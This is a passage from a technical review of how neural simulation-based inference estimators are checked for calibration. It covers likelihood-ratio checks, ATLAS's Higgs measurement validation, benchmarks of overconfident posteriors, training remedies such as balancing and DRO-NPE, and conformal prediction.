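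For this estimator, the average rises to 4.38 at θ = 2, so the error inflates the posterior at some parameter values relative to others. An average of 1.15 at every θ would be harmless, because a constant factor cancels from the posterior.

The identity can also fail for a perfectly trained network. Delaunoy describes NRE-B, a variant of ratio estimation whose ideal output includes an unknown factor that depends on the data. The factor cancels from the posterior at any given y, but it changes the average over y. A later variant, NRE-C, removes this factor.

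Passing this check is weak evidence, because any ratio that corresponds to a properly normalized likelihood will pass, even if the likelihood is wrong. For example, a ratio of 1 for every θ and y passes, although it makes the posterior equal to the prior. Dividing the learned ratio by its average at each θ also forces a pass. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara do this routinely, and they note that it does not repair local bias in the classifier. In the example with the doubled log ratio, this rescaling gives a likelihood of N(4θ/3, 2/3) instead of N(θ, 1).

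The average is also noisy when a few datasets have very large ratios. For the exact ratio with 1,000 simulations, its standard error is 0.01 at θ = 0, 0.06 at θ = 2 and 0.5 at θ = 4. At θ = 4, half of the expected total comes from datasets with y above 4, which make up about 0.2% of the draws. Roughly one in ten sets of 1,000 simulations contains no such dataset, and the average is then typically about 0.5 even for a perfect estimator. A failure at an extreme parameter value may therefore come from using too few simulations.

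### Reweighting simulations

The tester can also use the learned ratio to make simulations from one parameter value imitate simulations from another:

1. Simulate one batch of datasets at θ_a and another at θ_b.
2. Give each dataset in the θ_a batch the weight r(y | θ_b) / r(y | θ_a), using the learned ratio.
3. Compare histograms of the weighted θ_a batch with histograms of the θ_b batch.
4. Train a classifier to separate the two. If the ratio is exact, no classifier can do better than chance on fresh data.

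The evidence cancels from the weight, leaving a ratio of two likelihoods, so this check works for likelihood estimators too. The unknown factor in NRE-B also cancels.

In the running example, simulations at θ = 0 follow N(0, 1). Reweighting them to θ = 1 with the exact ratio, exp(y − 1/2), shifts their mean to 1. Doubling the log ratio shifts the mean to 2, and a constant ratio leaves it at 0. The table compares this check with the normalization identity and with the expected coverage of 95% regions.

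| Ratio | Average at θ = 0 | Average at θ = 2 | Center after reweighting to θ = 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Constant (prior-only) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Doubled log ratio | 1.15 | 4.38 | 2 | 87% |
| Doubled, then rescaled to average 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 85% |

Only reweighting reveals all three faults. Rescaling the doubled ratio even makes its coverage slightly worse, although it now satisfies the identity.

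*Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) notes that a classifier may fail to separate the batches because it is too weak, and suggests training another classifier on the same batches without the weights. If that classifier cannot separate them either, passing the check is little evidence that the learned ratio is accurate. If it can, this shows only that the classifier can detect the full difference between θ_a and θ_b. A harder control, as with the learned tests of posteriors, is to damage the ratio deliberately, for example by raising every log ratio by 10%, and see whether the classifier detects the change.

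Reweighting works best between parameter values that produce similar data. In importance sampling, 1,000 simulations at θ = 0 have an effective sample size of about 370 when reweighted to θ = 1, but only 18 when reweighted to θ = 2. Draws from the evidence are more spread out, so 1,000 of them have an effective sample size of about 230 at θ = 2. *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators* (2019) weights draws from the evidence by the learned ratio and compares them with simulations at the parameter value under test.

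### How ATLAS validates its learned ratios

Physicists at ATLAS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, used learned likelihood ratios to measure how often proton collisions produce "off-shell" Higgs bosons, which have far more than the particle's usual mass. They estimated the signal strength μ, which scales the predicted Higgs signal and equals 1 in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The signal interferes with background processes, so the distribution of the data changes with μ in a complicated way.

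The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, explains how the physics simplifies the validation. The ratio for a single collision event y is a weighted sum over physical processes J:

p(y | μ) / p_ref(y) = (1/ν(μ)) Σ_J f_J(μ) ν_J p_J(y) / p_ref(y)

Here ν_J is the expected number of events from process J at μ = 1, ν(μ) is the expected total, and the factors f_J(μ) come from theory. The reference p_ref replaces the evidence. The networks learn only the ratios p_J / p_ref, which do not depend on μ. The physicists can therefore validate a few fixed classifiers and then check the combination, instead of testing how one network behaves at every μ.

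These ratios have to be very accurate. In a traditional analysis, physicists sort events into a histogram by a classifier's output and use simulations to predict the count in each bin. A poor classifier then makes the measurement less sensitive but does not bias it. When the analysis uses the network's ratio directly, errors in the ratio multiply across events in the likelihood. In one version of the off-shell analysis in *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios*, the expected number of events is 564. If the ratio were 1% too high for every event at one value of μ, the likelihood of that value would be about 270 times too high.

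Before any testing, ATLAS built the reference from signal processes and excluded regions where the reference density is close to zero, because the ratios there would be huge and unstable. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024), each ratio came from an ensemble of 100 to 700 networks. To avoid overconfident ratios for rare events, the physicists divided the simulated events into ten parts so that no network evaluated events it had trained on. Training took about 4,000 GPU hours in the methods paper's simplified analysis, which used 500 networks per ensemble.

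The methods paper then describes several checks:

- The normalization identity, applied between pairs of processes. It can expose numerical problems when a classifier's output is very close to 0 or 1.
- Reweighting from one process to another, with histograms of many observables. One of these was a theoretically motivated quantity that the networks had not received as an input.
- A separate classifier, possibly larger than the original networks, that tries to tell reweighted events from real simulations of the target process.
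- Calibration curves, which group events by the predicted probability and compare it with the actual share of events from each class.
- The spread of predictions across the ensemble, which shows where training data are scarce.

A classifier that ignores some of the observables can still be perfectly calibrated, just as an estimator that uses only part of the data can pass SBC, so a calibration curve alone is not enough. Reweighting can reveal this problem if the tester checks an observable whose information the classifier missed.

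For the measurement, ATLAS found that the learned ratios agreed closely with ratios from histograms at μ = 0.3, where interference dominates, and at μ = 1.7, where the signal dominates. Simulations reweighted from μ = 1 also reproduced the distribution of a key observable at both values. A second network could not distinguish reweighted events from directly simulated ones, but ATLAS cautions that this test covers a limited part of the space of possible events and only confirms the results of the many histogram comparisons. Those histograms show only one or two dimensions at a time. These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they would not necessarily reveal a small one confined to rare combinations of observables.

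The new analysis raised the expected significance of the off-shell signal from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations on the same dataset. The observed significance was 2.5 standard deviations.

Validation gets harder as an analysis includes more systematic uncertainties, such as an imperfectly known detector response. ATLAS trains further ensembles to describe how each uncertainty changes the data, and a full analysis can have 100 to 200 of them. When an uncertainty barely changes the data, the correct classifier output is close to 1/2 for every event, and the ATLAS Collaboration notes that the checks are then less informative. The hybrid-methods paper proposes replacing each network's ratio with a ratio of two histograms of the network's output. This guarantees normalization and removes the need for a calibrated network, but the analyst still needs reweighting checks because the output must retain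 the relevant information.

ATLAS also guards against errors that remain after these checks. A biased ratio can change the distribution of the test statistic, so the physicists simulate many experiments at each μ and use the results to set the width of their confidence intervals. In the methods paper, they used 15,000 simulated experiments for each distribution shown. Events with negative weights cannot be resampled directly, so when a simulated sample contains them, ATLAS builds the experiments from reweighted reference events instead. The reweighting uses another set of learned ratios, which needs the same validation.

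Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara construct a weighted dataset from their learned model for which the best fit is guaranteed to be the parameter value that generated it. Recovering this value doesn't show that the learned ratios are correct, because the guarantee holds even if they are wrong. The authors therefore also compare fits to experiments generated by the model with fits to experiments from the original simulator.

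## How often neural estimators are overconfident, and what training can change

Hermans and colleagues used highest-density coverage to check seven common methods of simulation-based inference for overconfidence on seven problems. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem.

### The benchmark

Two of the methods are amortized: neural posterior estimation (NPE) and neural ratio estimation. Three are sequential and estimate the posterior, the likelihood and the ratio, respectively. The other two are versions of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older approach that uses no neural network and keeps the parameter draws whose simulated data most resemble the observation.

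One of the problems, SLCP, is an artificial one with a simple likelihood but a complicated posterior. The others concern particle scattering, an epidemic on a grid, a queue, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and the masses of merging black holes.

Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortized method and budget, Hermans and colleagues trained five networks and measured coverage on at least 5,000 fresh pairs, at credibility levels from 5% to 95%. For the non-amortized methods, they repeated the whole inference for each of 300 observations. They left out some combinations, including all the non-amortized methods on the two astronomy problems, because the computation would have taken too long.

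Overconfidence was most pronounced in non-amortized methods with small simulation budgets. This matters because the main reason to use a sequential method is to save simulations. But even large budgets did not guarantee conservative posteriors. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative, even though the non-amortized methods had the advantage of using the full budget on each observation. At the smallest budget, the non-amortized methods used about 307,000 simulations for the 300 observations, while an amortized network used 1,024 for all its test pairs. With 300 observations, the standard error of the coverage at the 50% level is about 3 percentage points, so small deviations in the non-amortized curves could be sampling noise.

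The benchmark covers at most three parameters. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results with more parameters but did not test this. They also assumed that the simulator describes reality correctly. Their results show that none of these methods is conservative by design. They can't be used to predict how often a scientist's own network will be overconfident, because that depends on the problem, the number of simulations and the training.

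### The cost of caution

Hermans and colleagues argue that approximate posteriors should err toward being too wide rather than too narrow at any simulation budget. In one example, they use a classifier to tell draws from the true posterior apart from draws from each of two approximations, one too narrow and one too wide. Both approximations score 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 means identical and 1 means no overlap, but only the narrow one would lead a scientist to reject plausible parameter values.

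Delaunoy bases this preference on Karl Popper's view that data can refute a theory but never verify it. If a wide posterior fails to rule out a wrong theory, later data can still refute that theory.

However, overly cautious estimators lose information. In the running example, an estimator with the right mean but twice the correct standard deviation has 95% regions that almost always contain the true parameter. But these regions extend 2.77 to either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for the prior's, so a scientist using them to exclude parameter values would exclude fewer than before seeing the data. The estimator's average gain over the prior, measured at the true parameters, is 0.03 nats, compared with 0.35 for the exact posterior.

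Halving the standard deviation loses 0.81 nats by the same measure, compared with 0.32 for doubling it. This supports preferring caution, but not unlimited caution, since the prior is conservative too.

### Causes

Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, attribute overconfidence at small simulation budgets to overfitting. Training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of simulated pairs of parameters and data. A flexible network can lower this average by concentrating density around the parameters in the training set, which makes its posteriors too narrow for new data.

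A linear version of the running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the analyst gives the estimator y and many inputs of pure noise, then fits a normal posterior whose mean is a weighted sum of all p inputs. With n simulations, the fitted standard deviation is about (1 − p/n) times the typical error on new data. The table shows the resulting coverage.

| Simulations | Inputs | Fitted standard deviation relative to actual error | Coverage of 95% regions |
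|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 94% |

Neural networks do not follow this formula exactly, but they have the same two errors. The fit looks too good on the training data, and the fitted mean is less accurate on new data. Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out simulations stops improving, reduces overfitting but may not eliminate it.

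Hermans and colleagues raise the possibility that, in sequential methods, each round reinforces the overconfidence of the one before. The running example with y = 2 shows why this is plausible. Suppose the first round returns the narrow posterior, with half the correct standard deviation, and the second round draws its parameters from it. The exact posterior has 4.6% of its probability more than 1.41 from its mean, but only about one second-round simulation in 16,000 would use a parameter that far out.

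ABC can be overconfident for a different reason. With 1,024 simulations, the version that Hermans and colleagues used keeps the 100 draws closest to the observation, even if none is very close. In the running example with y = 4, the closest tenth of the simulations have an average y of only about 2.5. The resulting posterior has a mean of 1.24 instead of 2, and its standard deviation of 0.76, hardly larger than the correct 0.71, is too small to make up for that error.

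### Recent evidence

Newer tests of standard NPE also show overconfidence. Laplante and colleagues trained it on four benchmark simulators with two to five parameters, using five simulation budgets and five random seeds. NPE was overconfident on SLCP and Lotka–Volterra, especially at small budgets but also at larger ones. On the other two simulators, it was close to calibrated on average, although its calibration varied a lot between runs in some settings. They trained without early stopping or other regularization, so their networks probably overfitted more than carefully tuned ones would.

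They also tested it on CAMELS, a collection of simulated universes. The task was to infer the density of matter and the strength of its clustering from 39 summary statistics, with 900 simulations for training and 100 for testing. Standard NPE was severely overconfident. With 100 test simulations, the standard error of the measured coverage at the 50% level is 5 percentage points, so this test could not have detected mild miscalibration.

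Much recent work replaces normalizing flows with diffusion models or flow matching, which generate posterior samples by gradually transforming noise. Evidence on their coverage is still limited. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) presents a software library for these methods and reports well-calibrated coverage in every configuration tested. It also reports average accuracies between 0.50 and 0.56 for classifiers trained to separate true from estimated posterior draws, where 0.50 is ideal. These accuracies are weak evidence about coverage. In the running example, a posterior that is either 22% too narrow or 28% too wide gives an accuracy of 0.56, and the narrow posterior's 95% regions contain the true parameter only 87% of the time. The coverage tests are therefore more relevant, though Amerio developed the library and ran them on standard benchmarks.

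*Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) compares several samplers, including flow-matching and diffusion models, on a two-dimensional Gaussian problem. The samplers' TARP curves were all close to the diagonal, but this Gaussian problem is much easier than most scientific applications.

Several recent applications report that their estimators passed:

- Hough and Bloom (2026), in *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, inferred 16 properties of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. Their network passed SBC and coverage tests on nearly 5,000 held-out simulations. They found that calibration improved when the network also had to infer each star's luminosity, although the radius and temperature already determine it.
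- Zelmer, Bulbul and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures*, passed SBC and TARP on simulated catalogs of galaxy clusters. They had reduced the model from 23 parameters to 11, partly because current methods seem to converge less easily with more parameters. They have not yet applied the network to real data.
- *Robust CMB B-mode analysis with Needlet-ILC and simulation-based inference* shows TARP curves for different training budgets and judges coverage sufficient with 25,000 simulations.
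- *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) reports excellent TARP calibration for a model of exploding stars. The paper interprets any part of a TARP curve above the diagonal as underconfidence, which is wrong at low credibility levels but matters little for a curve that follows the diagonal closely.

In 2025, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues found that one of the neural estimators they examined for decision-making models passed ordinary SBC but failed posterior SBC on real datasets.

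Published applications are a selected sample, because researchers whose network fails a check can retrain it, run more simulations or simplify the model before they publish, and some failures never appear in print. Papers that propose remedies may have the opposite bias, because a remedy helps most on problems where the standard method fails. Neither kind of paper gives a reliable estimate of how often the networks scientists use are overconfident.

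### Averaging over networks

The simplest remedy is to train several networks and average their posteriors. The average is wider than the individual posteriors if they have different centers. Suppose each network in the running example returns a normal distribution with half the correct standard deviation, and its mean is off by a random error with variance 3/8. A single network's 95% regions then contain the true parameter 54% of the time. Averaging many such networks gives the correct posterior, because the spread of their means adds the missing variance. But if every network's posterior has the correct mean and is too narrow, the average is too narrow as well.

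Hermans and colleagues averaged five networks trained on the same simulations from different random starting points. The ensemble's coverage was consistently higher than the average coverage of single networks, and larger ensembles raised it further. Ensembles are easy to use with amortized methods, but averaging does not guarantee adequate coverage, and some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a random resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct simulations.

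A Bayesian neural network averages over a whole distribution of networks instead of a handful:

q(θ | y) = ∫ q(θ | y, w) p(w | D) dw

Here w stands for the network's weights and D for the training simulations. When simulations are scarce, many weights fit them about equally well, so the average over them should be wide. The result depends on the prior over weights, and it is hard to tell what posteriors the network will return under a given prior. Delaunoy therefore starts from a prior over the functions the network can represent and converts it into a prior over weights.

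Delaunoy reports that estimators using Bayesian neural networks are less overconfident than similar estimators without them. The method needs no extra penalty during training, and he recommends it for simulators that need so much computation that only a few training runs are possible. The evidence is again empirical. The distribution over network weights is difficult to compute, so in practice the analyst has to approximate it, in addition to the approximation the estimator already makes.

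### The balance condition

Balancing, which Delaunoy developed with Hermans and others, adds a penalty to the training of a ratio estimator. The penalty grows as the classifier d departs from the condition

E_genuine[d(θ, y)] + E_shuffled[d(θ, y)] = 1

The best possible classifier, d*, satisfies this condition, so the penalty does not rule it out. Analysts can also apply balancing to a posterior estimator by converting its density into a classifier, d = q(θ | y) / (q(θ | y) + p(θ)).

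To see why the condition favors caution, we can apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to any classifier that satisfies it. This gives

E_genuine[d*(θ, y) / d(θ, y)] ≥ 1

On genuine pairs, the ratio of the best classifier's probability to the balanced classifier's averages at least 1, so a balanced classifier cannot be more confident than the best one on all genuine pairs.

This result does not guarantee conservative posteriors. In the running example, the ratio estimator that doubles every log ratio has 87% coverage at the 95% level. Multiplying all its ratios by a suitable constant makes it satisfy the balance condition, but the constant cancels out of the posterior, so the coverage is still 87%. Balancing does tend to help, and Delaunoy summarizes balanced estimators as often either close to calibrated or underconfident.

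### Training on coverage

A more direct approach is to penalize poor coverage during training. In *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, Falkiewicz and colleagues use the share f from the highest-density coverage test, which is the share of the estimator's probability that has a lower density than the true parameter. For each batch of N training pairs, they

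1. estimate f for every pair, using 16 parameter draws from the prior and weighting them by the estimated posterior,
2. sort the N values from smallest to largest,
3. compare each sorted value fᵢ with i/N, which is approximately where it should be if f is uniform,
4. add the penalty to the usual loss.

The total loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | yᵢ) + λ (1/N) Σ (i/N − fᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper omits the minus sign before the first term.) For the narrow estimator in the running example, the middle value of f is about 0.18 instead of 0.5, so the penalty is large. To allow posteriors that are too wide, Falkiewicz and colleagues count only the cases in which fᵢ is below i/N. Counting draws and sorting both involve abrupt jumps, which ordinary gradient training cannot handle, so they replace these steps with smooth approximations when computing gradients.

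Falkiewicz and colleagues tested this one-sided penalty on six of Hermans and colleagues' problems, with eight simulation budgets and 10,000 test pairs. Ratio estimators became conservative in every case except SLCP with 1,024 simulations. Posterior estimators remained overconfident on the gravitational-wave problem at every budget. Falkiewicz and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a penalty that was too weak, and say that a larger λ would easily fix the gravitational-wave result. The two-sided version, which also penalizes excess width, worked on only some of the problems.

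The penalized ratio estimators usually put more density on the true parameters than balanced ones, and came close to ordinary ratio estimators. A stronger penalty made the posteriors more conservative but lowered the density at the true parameters. Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest λ that makes coverage conservative. The penalty roughly doubled training time on a GPU.

An estimator whose coverage penalty is exactly zero under infinite sampling is provably calibrated, or conservative if the penalty is one-sided, but training on finite data is not guaranteed to achieve this. An estimator that returns the prior also has zero penalty, so the objective must still include the usual loss. Training on coverage also makes a later coverage check weaker evidence about the finished network.

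### Distributionally robust training

Laplante and colleagues try to reduce overfitting instead. Because the training simulations may not represent the simulator exactly, their method, DRO-NPE, minimizes the largest average loss over all distributions of (θ, y) within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training set. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

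Computing the worst case exactly is expensive, so in practice they minimize

L + ε √( (1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(θᵢ, yᵢ)‖² )

where ℓ = −log q(θ | y) is the loss for one pair and ∇ℓ measures how quickly it changes when the parameters or data shift slightly. A posterior with sharp peaks around the training parameters has large gradients and therefore a large penalty.

In the running example, the square root is 1.6 for the exact posterior, 6.3 for the narrow estimator and 1.0 for the prior-only estimator. If the analyst has unlimited simulations and considers only normal posteriors centered on y/2, the penalty raises the best variance from 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.58ε. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 15% too large and the 95% regions have 97.5% coverage. The penalty loses some information even when there is no overfitting to correct, so ε should shrink as the number of simulations grows.

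Laplante and colleagues prove that if ε is large enough, the worst-case loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss over all possible simulations. That loss, apart from a constant, in turn limits how far coverage can be from the credibility level. Three gaps separate this theorem from a guarantee for a trained network:

- The value of ε that ensures the bound is far too large to be useful, so they choose a smaller one by testing candidates on held-out simulations.
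- The objective they minimize leaves out a remainder term that they expect to be small.
- The constant is the unknown entropy of the true posterior, so the bound does not translate into a coverage figure.

The first gap is hard to close with more simulations. CAMELS has 41 dimensions (39 summary statistics and two parameters), so the theoretical ε shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/41). Halving ε would take about two trillion times as many simulations. Even without the other gaps, the bound on coverage is loose, because an average divergence of 0.02 nats from the true posterior still allows a coverage error of 10 percentage points.

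### Comparing the remedies

Laplante and colleagues compared DRO-NPE against balancing and the coverage penalty, using the same network architecture for all three. Two Moons is a small artificial problem, and inverse kinematics means finding the joint positions that put the end of an arm at a given point.

| Method | SLCP | Lotka–Volterra | Two Moons | Inverse kinematics | CAMELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
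| Standard NPE | Overconfident | Overconfident | Near calibrated on average | Near calibrated on average | Severely overconfident |
| Balancing | Conservative | Overconfident at small budgets | Too wide at large budgets | Overconfident at small budgets, too wide at large ones | Strongly overconfident |
| Coverage penalty | Not reliably conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative, some runs unstable | Overconfident |
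| DRO-NPE | Conservative | Slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations | Near calibrated | Near calibrated | Closest to calibrated |

DRO-NPE also had the best log scores overall, so it did not achieve its coverage just by widening every posterior. Balancing did worse than expected from Delaunoy's summary. Laplante and colleagues suggest that the balancing penalty for posterior estimators relies on an approximation that is inaccurate early in training.

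These results favor DRO-NPE, but its developers ran the comparison. Balancing and the coverage penalty also looked better when their own developers tested them. Early stopping, which the main comparison did not use, might narrow the differences. An independent test with well-tuned baselines would be more convincing.

Results also depend on ε. On Lotka–Volterra with 2,048 simulations, test loss was lowest at ε = 0.14, and larger values made the posteriors too wide. Choosing ε by the coverage error at a single credibility level also tended to give posteriors that were too wide, while choosing it by ranking distances to a fixed reference point left them overconfident. Laplante and colleagues got the best coverage by measuring how far the ranks of the estimated density were from uniform at each observation, which requires a second learned model.

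With ε fixed, DRO-NPE takes about 1.25 times as long to train as standard NPE on a GPU and twice as long on a CPU. Searching for ε adds much more time. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, one training run took 93 seconds and the full procedure took 1,521 seconds. If the simulator is slow, this is still little time compared with running more simulations. Laplante and colleagues suggest combining DRO-NPE with ensembles, or with methods that correct the credible regions after training.

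## Conformal prediction as a guarantee of coverage

A network trained with any of the training remedies may still be overconfident. Conformal prediction uses fresh simulated pairs to adjust the trained network's credible regions without changing the network. The adjusted regions have at least the stated expected coverage, even if the network is poor.

### The procedure

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. To apply it to a posterior estimator, the analyst

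1. chooses a score s(θ, y) that is higher when θ agrees less well with the estimator's output at y,
2. simulates n pairs that the estimator did not train on and computes the score of each,
3. sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold t, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up,
4. reports, for the real observation y_o, all parameter values with s(θ, y_o) ≤ t.

The usual score is −q(θ | y), the negative of the estimated density, so the region contains every parameter value whose estimated density exceeds a fixed cutoff. With 999 calibration pairs and a 90% level, k is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. With fewer than nine pairs at the same level, k is larger than n, and only the whole parameter space guarantees coverage.

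### Why the coverage holds

Treat the real case as pair number n + 1, with an unknown true parameter θ* and therefore an unknown score. If it comes from the same prior and simulator as the calibration pairs, all n + 1 scores are exchangeable. Without ties, the real case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The region contains θ* exactly when that rank is at most k, so

P(θ* ∈ C(y_o)) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

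Rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it.

Conformal prediction ranks one simulated pair among others, so its coverage guarantee holds even when the estimator is inexact. The argument behind SBC requires an exact estimator because SBC ranks θ* among the estimator's draws. The conformal guarantee only requires the analyst to fix the score before looking at the calibration pairs.

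The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over real cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), assuming independent pairs, no ties and no rounding of k. The standard deviation around 90% is 3.0 percentage points with 99 calibration pairs, 0.95 with 999 and 0.3 with 9,999.

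An analyst who wants more assurance can use a higher threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a binomial formula for choosing it. With 999 calibration pairs, using about the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th makes it 95% likely that the calibration set gives at least 90% coverage.

### Valid regions from poor estimators

The table applies the procedure to the running example, with the density score, a 90% level and a large calibration set.

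| Estimator | Its own 90% interval | Conformal interval | Coverage, y = 0 | Coverage, y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | y/2 ± 1.16 | y/2 ± 1.16 | 90% | 90% |
| Narrow | y/2 ± 0.58 | y/2 ± 1.16 | 90% | 90% |
| Shifted up by half a standard deviation | y/2 + 0.35 ± 1.16 | y/2 + 0.35 ± 1.30 | 90% | 90% |
| Prior-only | 0 ± 1.64 | 0 ± 1.64 | 98% | 31% |
| Upper half only | y/2 to y/2 + 1.16 | Whole line | 100% | 100% |

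Conformal prediction fully corrects the narrow estimator's coverage by doubling the length of its interval. The estimator itself assigns this longer interval a probability of 99.9%.

The other faults are harder to correct with conformal prediction. The shifted estimator's interval gets 12% longer but stays off-center. The prior-only estimator already has the right expected coverage, so its interval stays 1.4 times as long as the exact one. The upper-half estimator gives zero density to half of the true parameters, so the density cutoff falls to zero and the region includes every parameter value.

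Once the analyst has adjusted the regions, their expected coverage is the same for a poor estimator as for a good one. The analyst can instead judge the estimator by the size of the regions, because a poor estimator needs larger regions to reach the same coverage.

Conformal prediction can make an exact estimator's regions worse at individual observations. Suppose half of all datasets give a posterior with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half give one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Densities are ten times higher in the second group, but conformal prediction with the density score uses the same cutoff for both. The resulting 90% regions contain the truth 81% of the time in the first group and 99% in the second, whereas the estimator's own 90% regions would contain it 90% of the time in both.

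### Conditional coverage

As Delaunoy points out, conformal prediction guarantees expected coverage, so its regions may be wrong for particular observations or parameter values. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

Vovk proves that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution of continuous data without returning useless regions. Suppose a method has this guarantee at the 90% level, and the simulator is then changed only for data extremely close to y_o, so that the parameters behind such data come from some remote range. If the affected neighborhood is small enough, the calibration pairs will almost certainly fall outside it, so the method returns the same region at y_o as before. For the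 guarantee to hold under the changed simulator, that region must already include most of the remote range. The range could be anywhere and of any length, so the region must be infinitely long with a probability of at least 90%.

The proof does not apply to an observation that has a positive probability of recurring exactly. If the data are a small count, for example, the analyst can calibrate using only the simulated pairs with the same count.

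Barber and colleagues asked whether it would be easier to achieve a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group of observations that makes up at least 10% of the total. A method with 99.5% expected coverage satisfies this automatically. Misses occur in only 0.5% of cases, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this crude solution. With the exact posterior in the running example, this solution makes the intervals 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals.

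Useful guarantees are possible when the analyst restricts the groups. The simplest option is to divide the observations into a few fixed groups and find a separate threshold for each. Barber and colleagues also considered all groups that form a ball in the space of observations. This works if there are many more calibration pairs than dimensions, but the strict form they analyzed is no better than the crude solution once the data have 2n + 1 or more dimensions. With 999 calibration pairs, the limit is 1,999 dimensions. Each gravitational-wave signal in the earlier example has 16,384, so the analyst would have to compress the data first. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists another option, which requires the coverage errors to average to zero when weighted by functions of the data. The choice of functions determines how local the guarantee is.

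These results apply to methods that have to work for every distribution. An analyst who assumes that the posterior changes smoothly with the data can approach conditional coverage as the number of simulations grows. The regression and classifier tests at a single observation rely on the same kind of assumption.

### Locally adaptive regions

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, adapt two local versions of conformal prediction to simulation-based inference.

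One version, LoCart, uses a regression tree to predict the score from the data. The tree divides the possible observations into groups with similar scores, and each group gets its own threshold. If the analyst builds the tree and sets the thresholds on separate calibration pairs, the coverage guarantee holds within each group.

The other version, CDF, replaces the density score with the share of the estimator's draws that have at least as high a density as θ. The highest-density coverage curve uses the same share. In effect, the method finds the credibility level at which the measured coverage is 90% and reports the estimator's region at that level. The level is 99.9% for the narrow estimator and 90% for the exact estimator with two kinds of datasets, so the exact estimator's coverage is now right in both groups.

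Estimating a level as high as 99.9% requires many posterior draws. If more than 10% of the true parameters have a lower density than every draw, the region becomes the whole parameter space. With 1,000 draws per dataset, the narrow estimator is already close to this limit, at about 9%.

The CDF version guarantees expected coverage for any estimator, but its conditional coverage depends on the estimator's accuracy. Cabezas and colleagues bound the error in conditional coverage at a given observation by √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the estimated posterior from the true one.

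LoCart can approach conditional coverage even with an inaccurate estimator, given enough calibration pairs. However, it can't correct a region's location. With very narrow groups, LoCart would give the prior-only estimator an interval from −2.91 to 2.91 at y = 4. This interval has the correct 90% coverage at that observation but is 2.5 times as long as the exact interval, which runs from 0.84 to 3.16.

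Cabezas and colleagues tested both versions on ten benchmark problems with known posteriors. They used 8,000 simulations to train each estimator and 2,000 to calibrate 90% regions. At each test observation, they drew 1,000 parameters from the true posterior and measured how far the share that fell inside the region was from 90%.

With normalizing flows, both local versions had significantly smaller conditional errors than the competing methods on eight of the ten problems. Ordinary conformal prediction did better on the Lotka–Volterra model. With a diffusion model, LoCart was among the best methods on seven problems. With only 2,000 simulations in total, LoCart did about as well as ordinary conformal prediction, while the CDF version was among the best on nine problems.

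LoCart's adjustment increased the average area of the regions from 8.1 to 9.9 on a mixture of two Gaussians, but reduced it from 0.069 to 0.051 on Two Moons because the original regions there were too large.

These results are encouraging, but most of the problems had only ten test observations with known posteriors, so the measured errors may not be typical of other observations. Cabezas and colleagues used the same calibration pairs to build the tree and set the thresholds, to make the most of the available simulations. They found that this had little effect on expected coverage, but it means the proof does not strictly apply to the version they tested. Each group had to contain at least 300 of the 2,000 pairs, so there were at most six groups, and the coverage is local only in the sense that it applies to a large group of observations.

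LoCart was also tested on a model of brain signals with three parameters, examined two at a time. Ordinary conformal prediction gave large regions for all three pairs and the estimator's own regions were always small, while LoCart's varied in size from pair to pair. This shows that LoCart adapts, but the true posterior is unknown here, so we can't tell whether it adapts correctly.

### Weighting for a known shift

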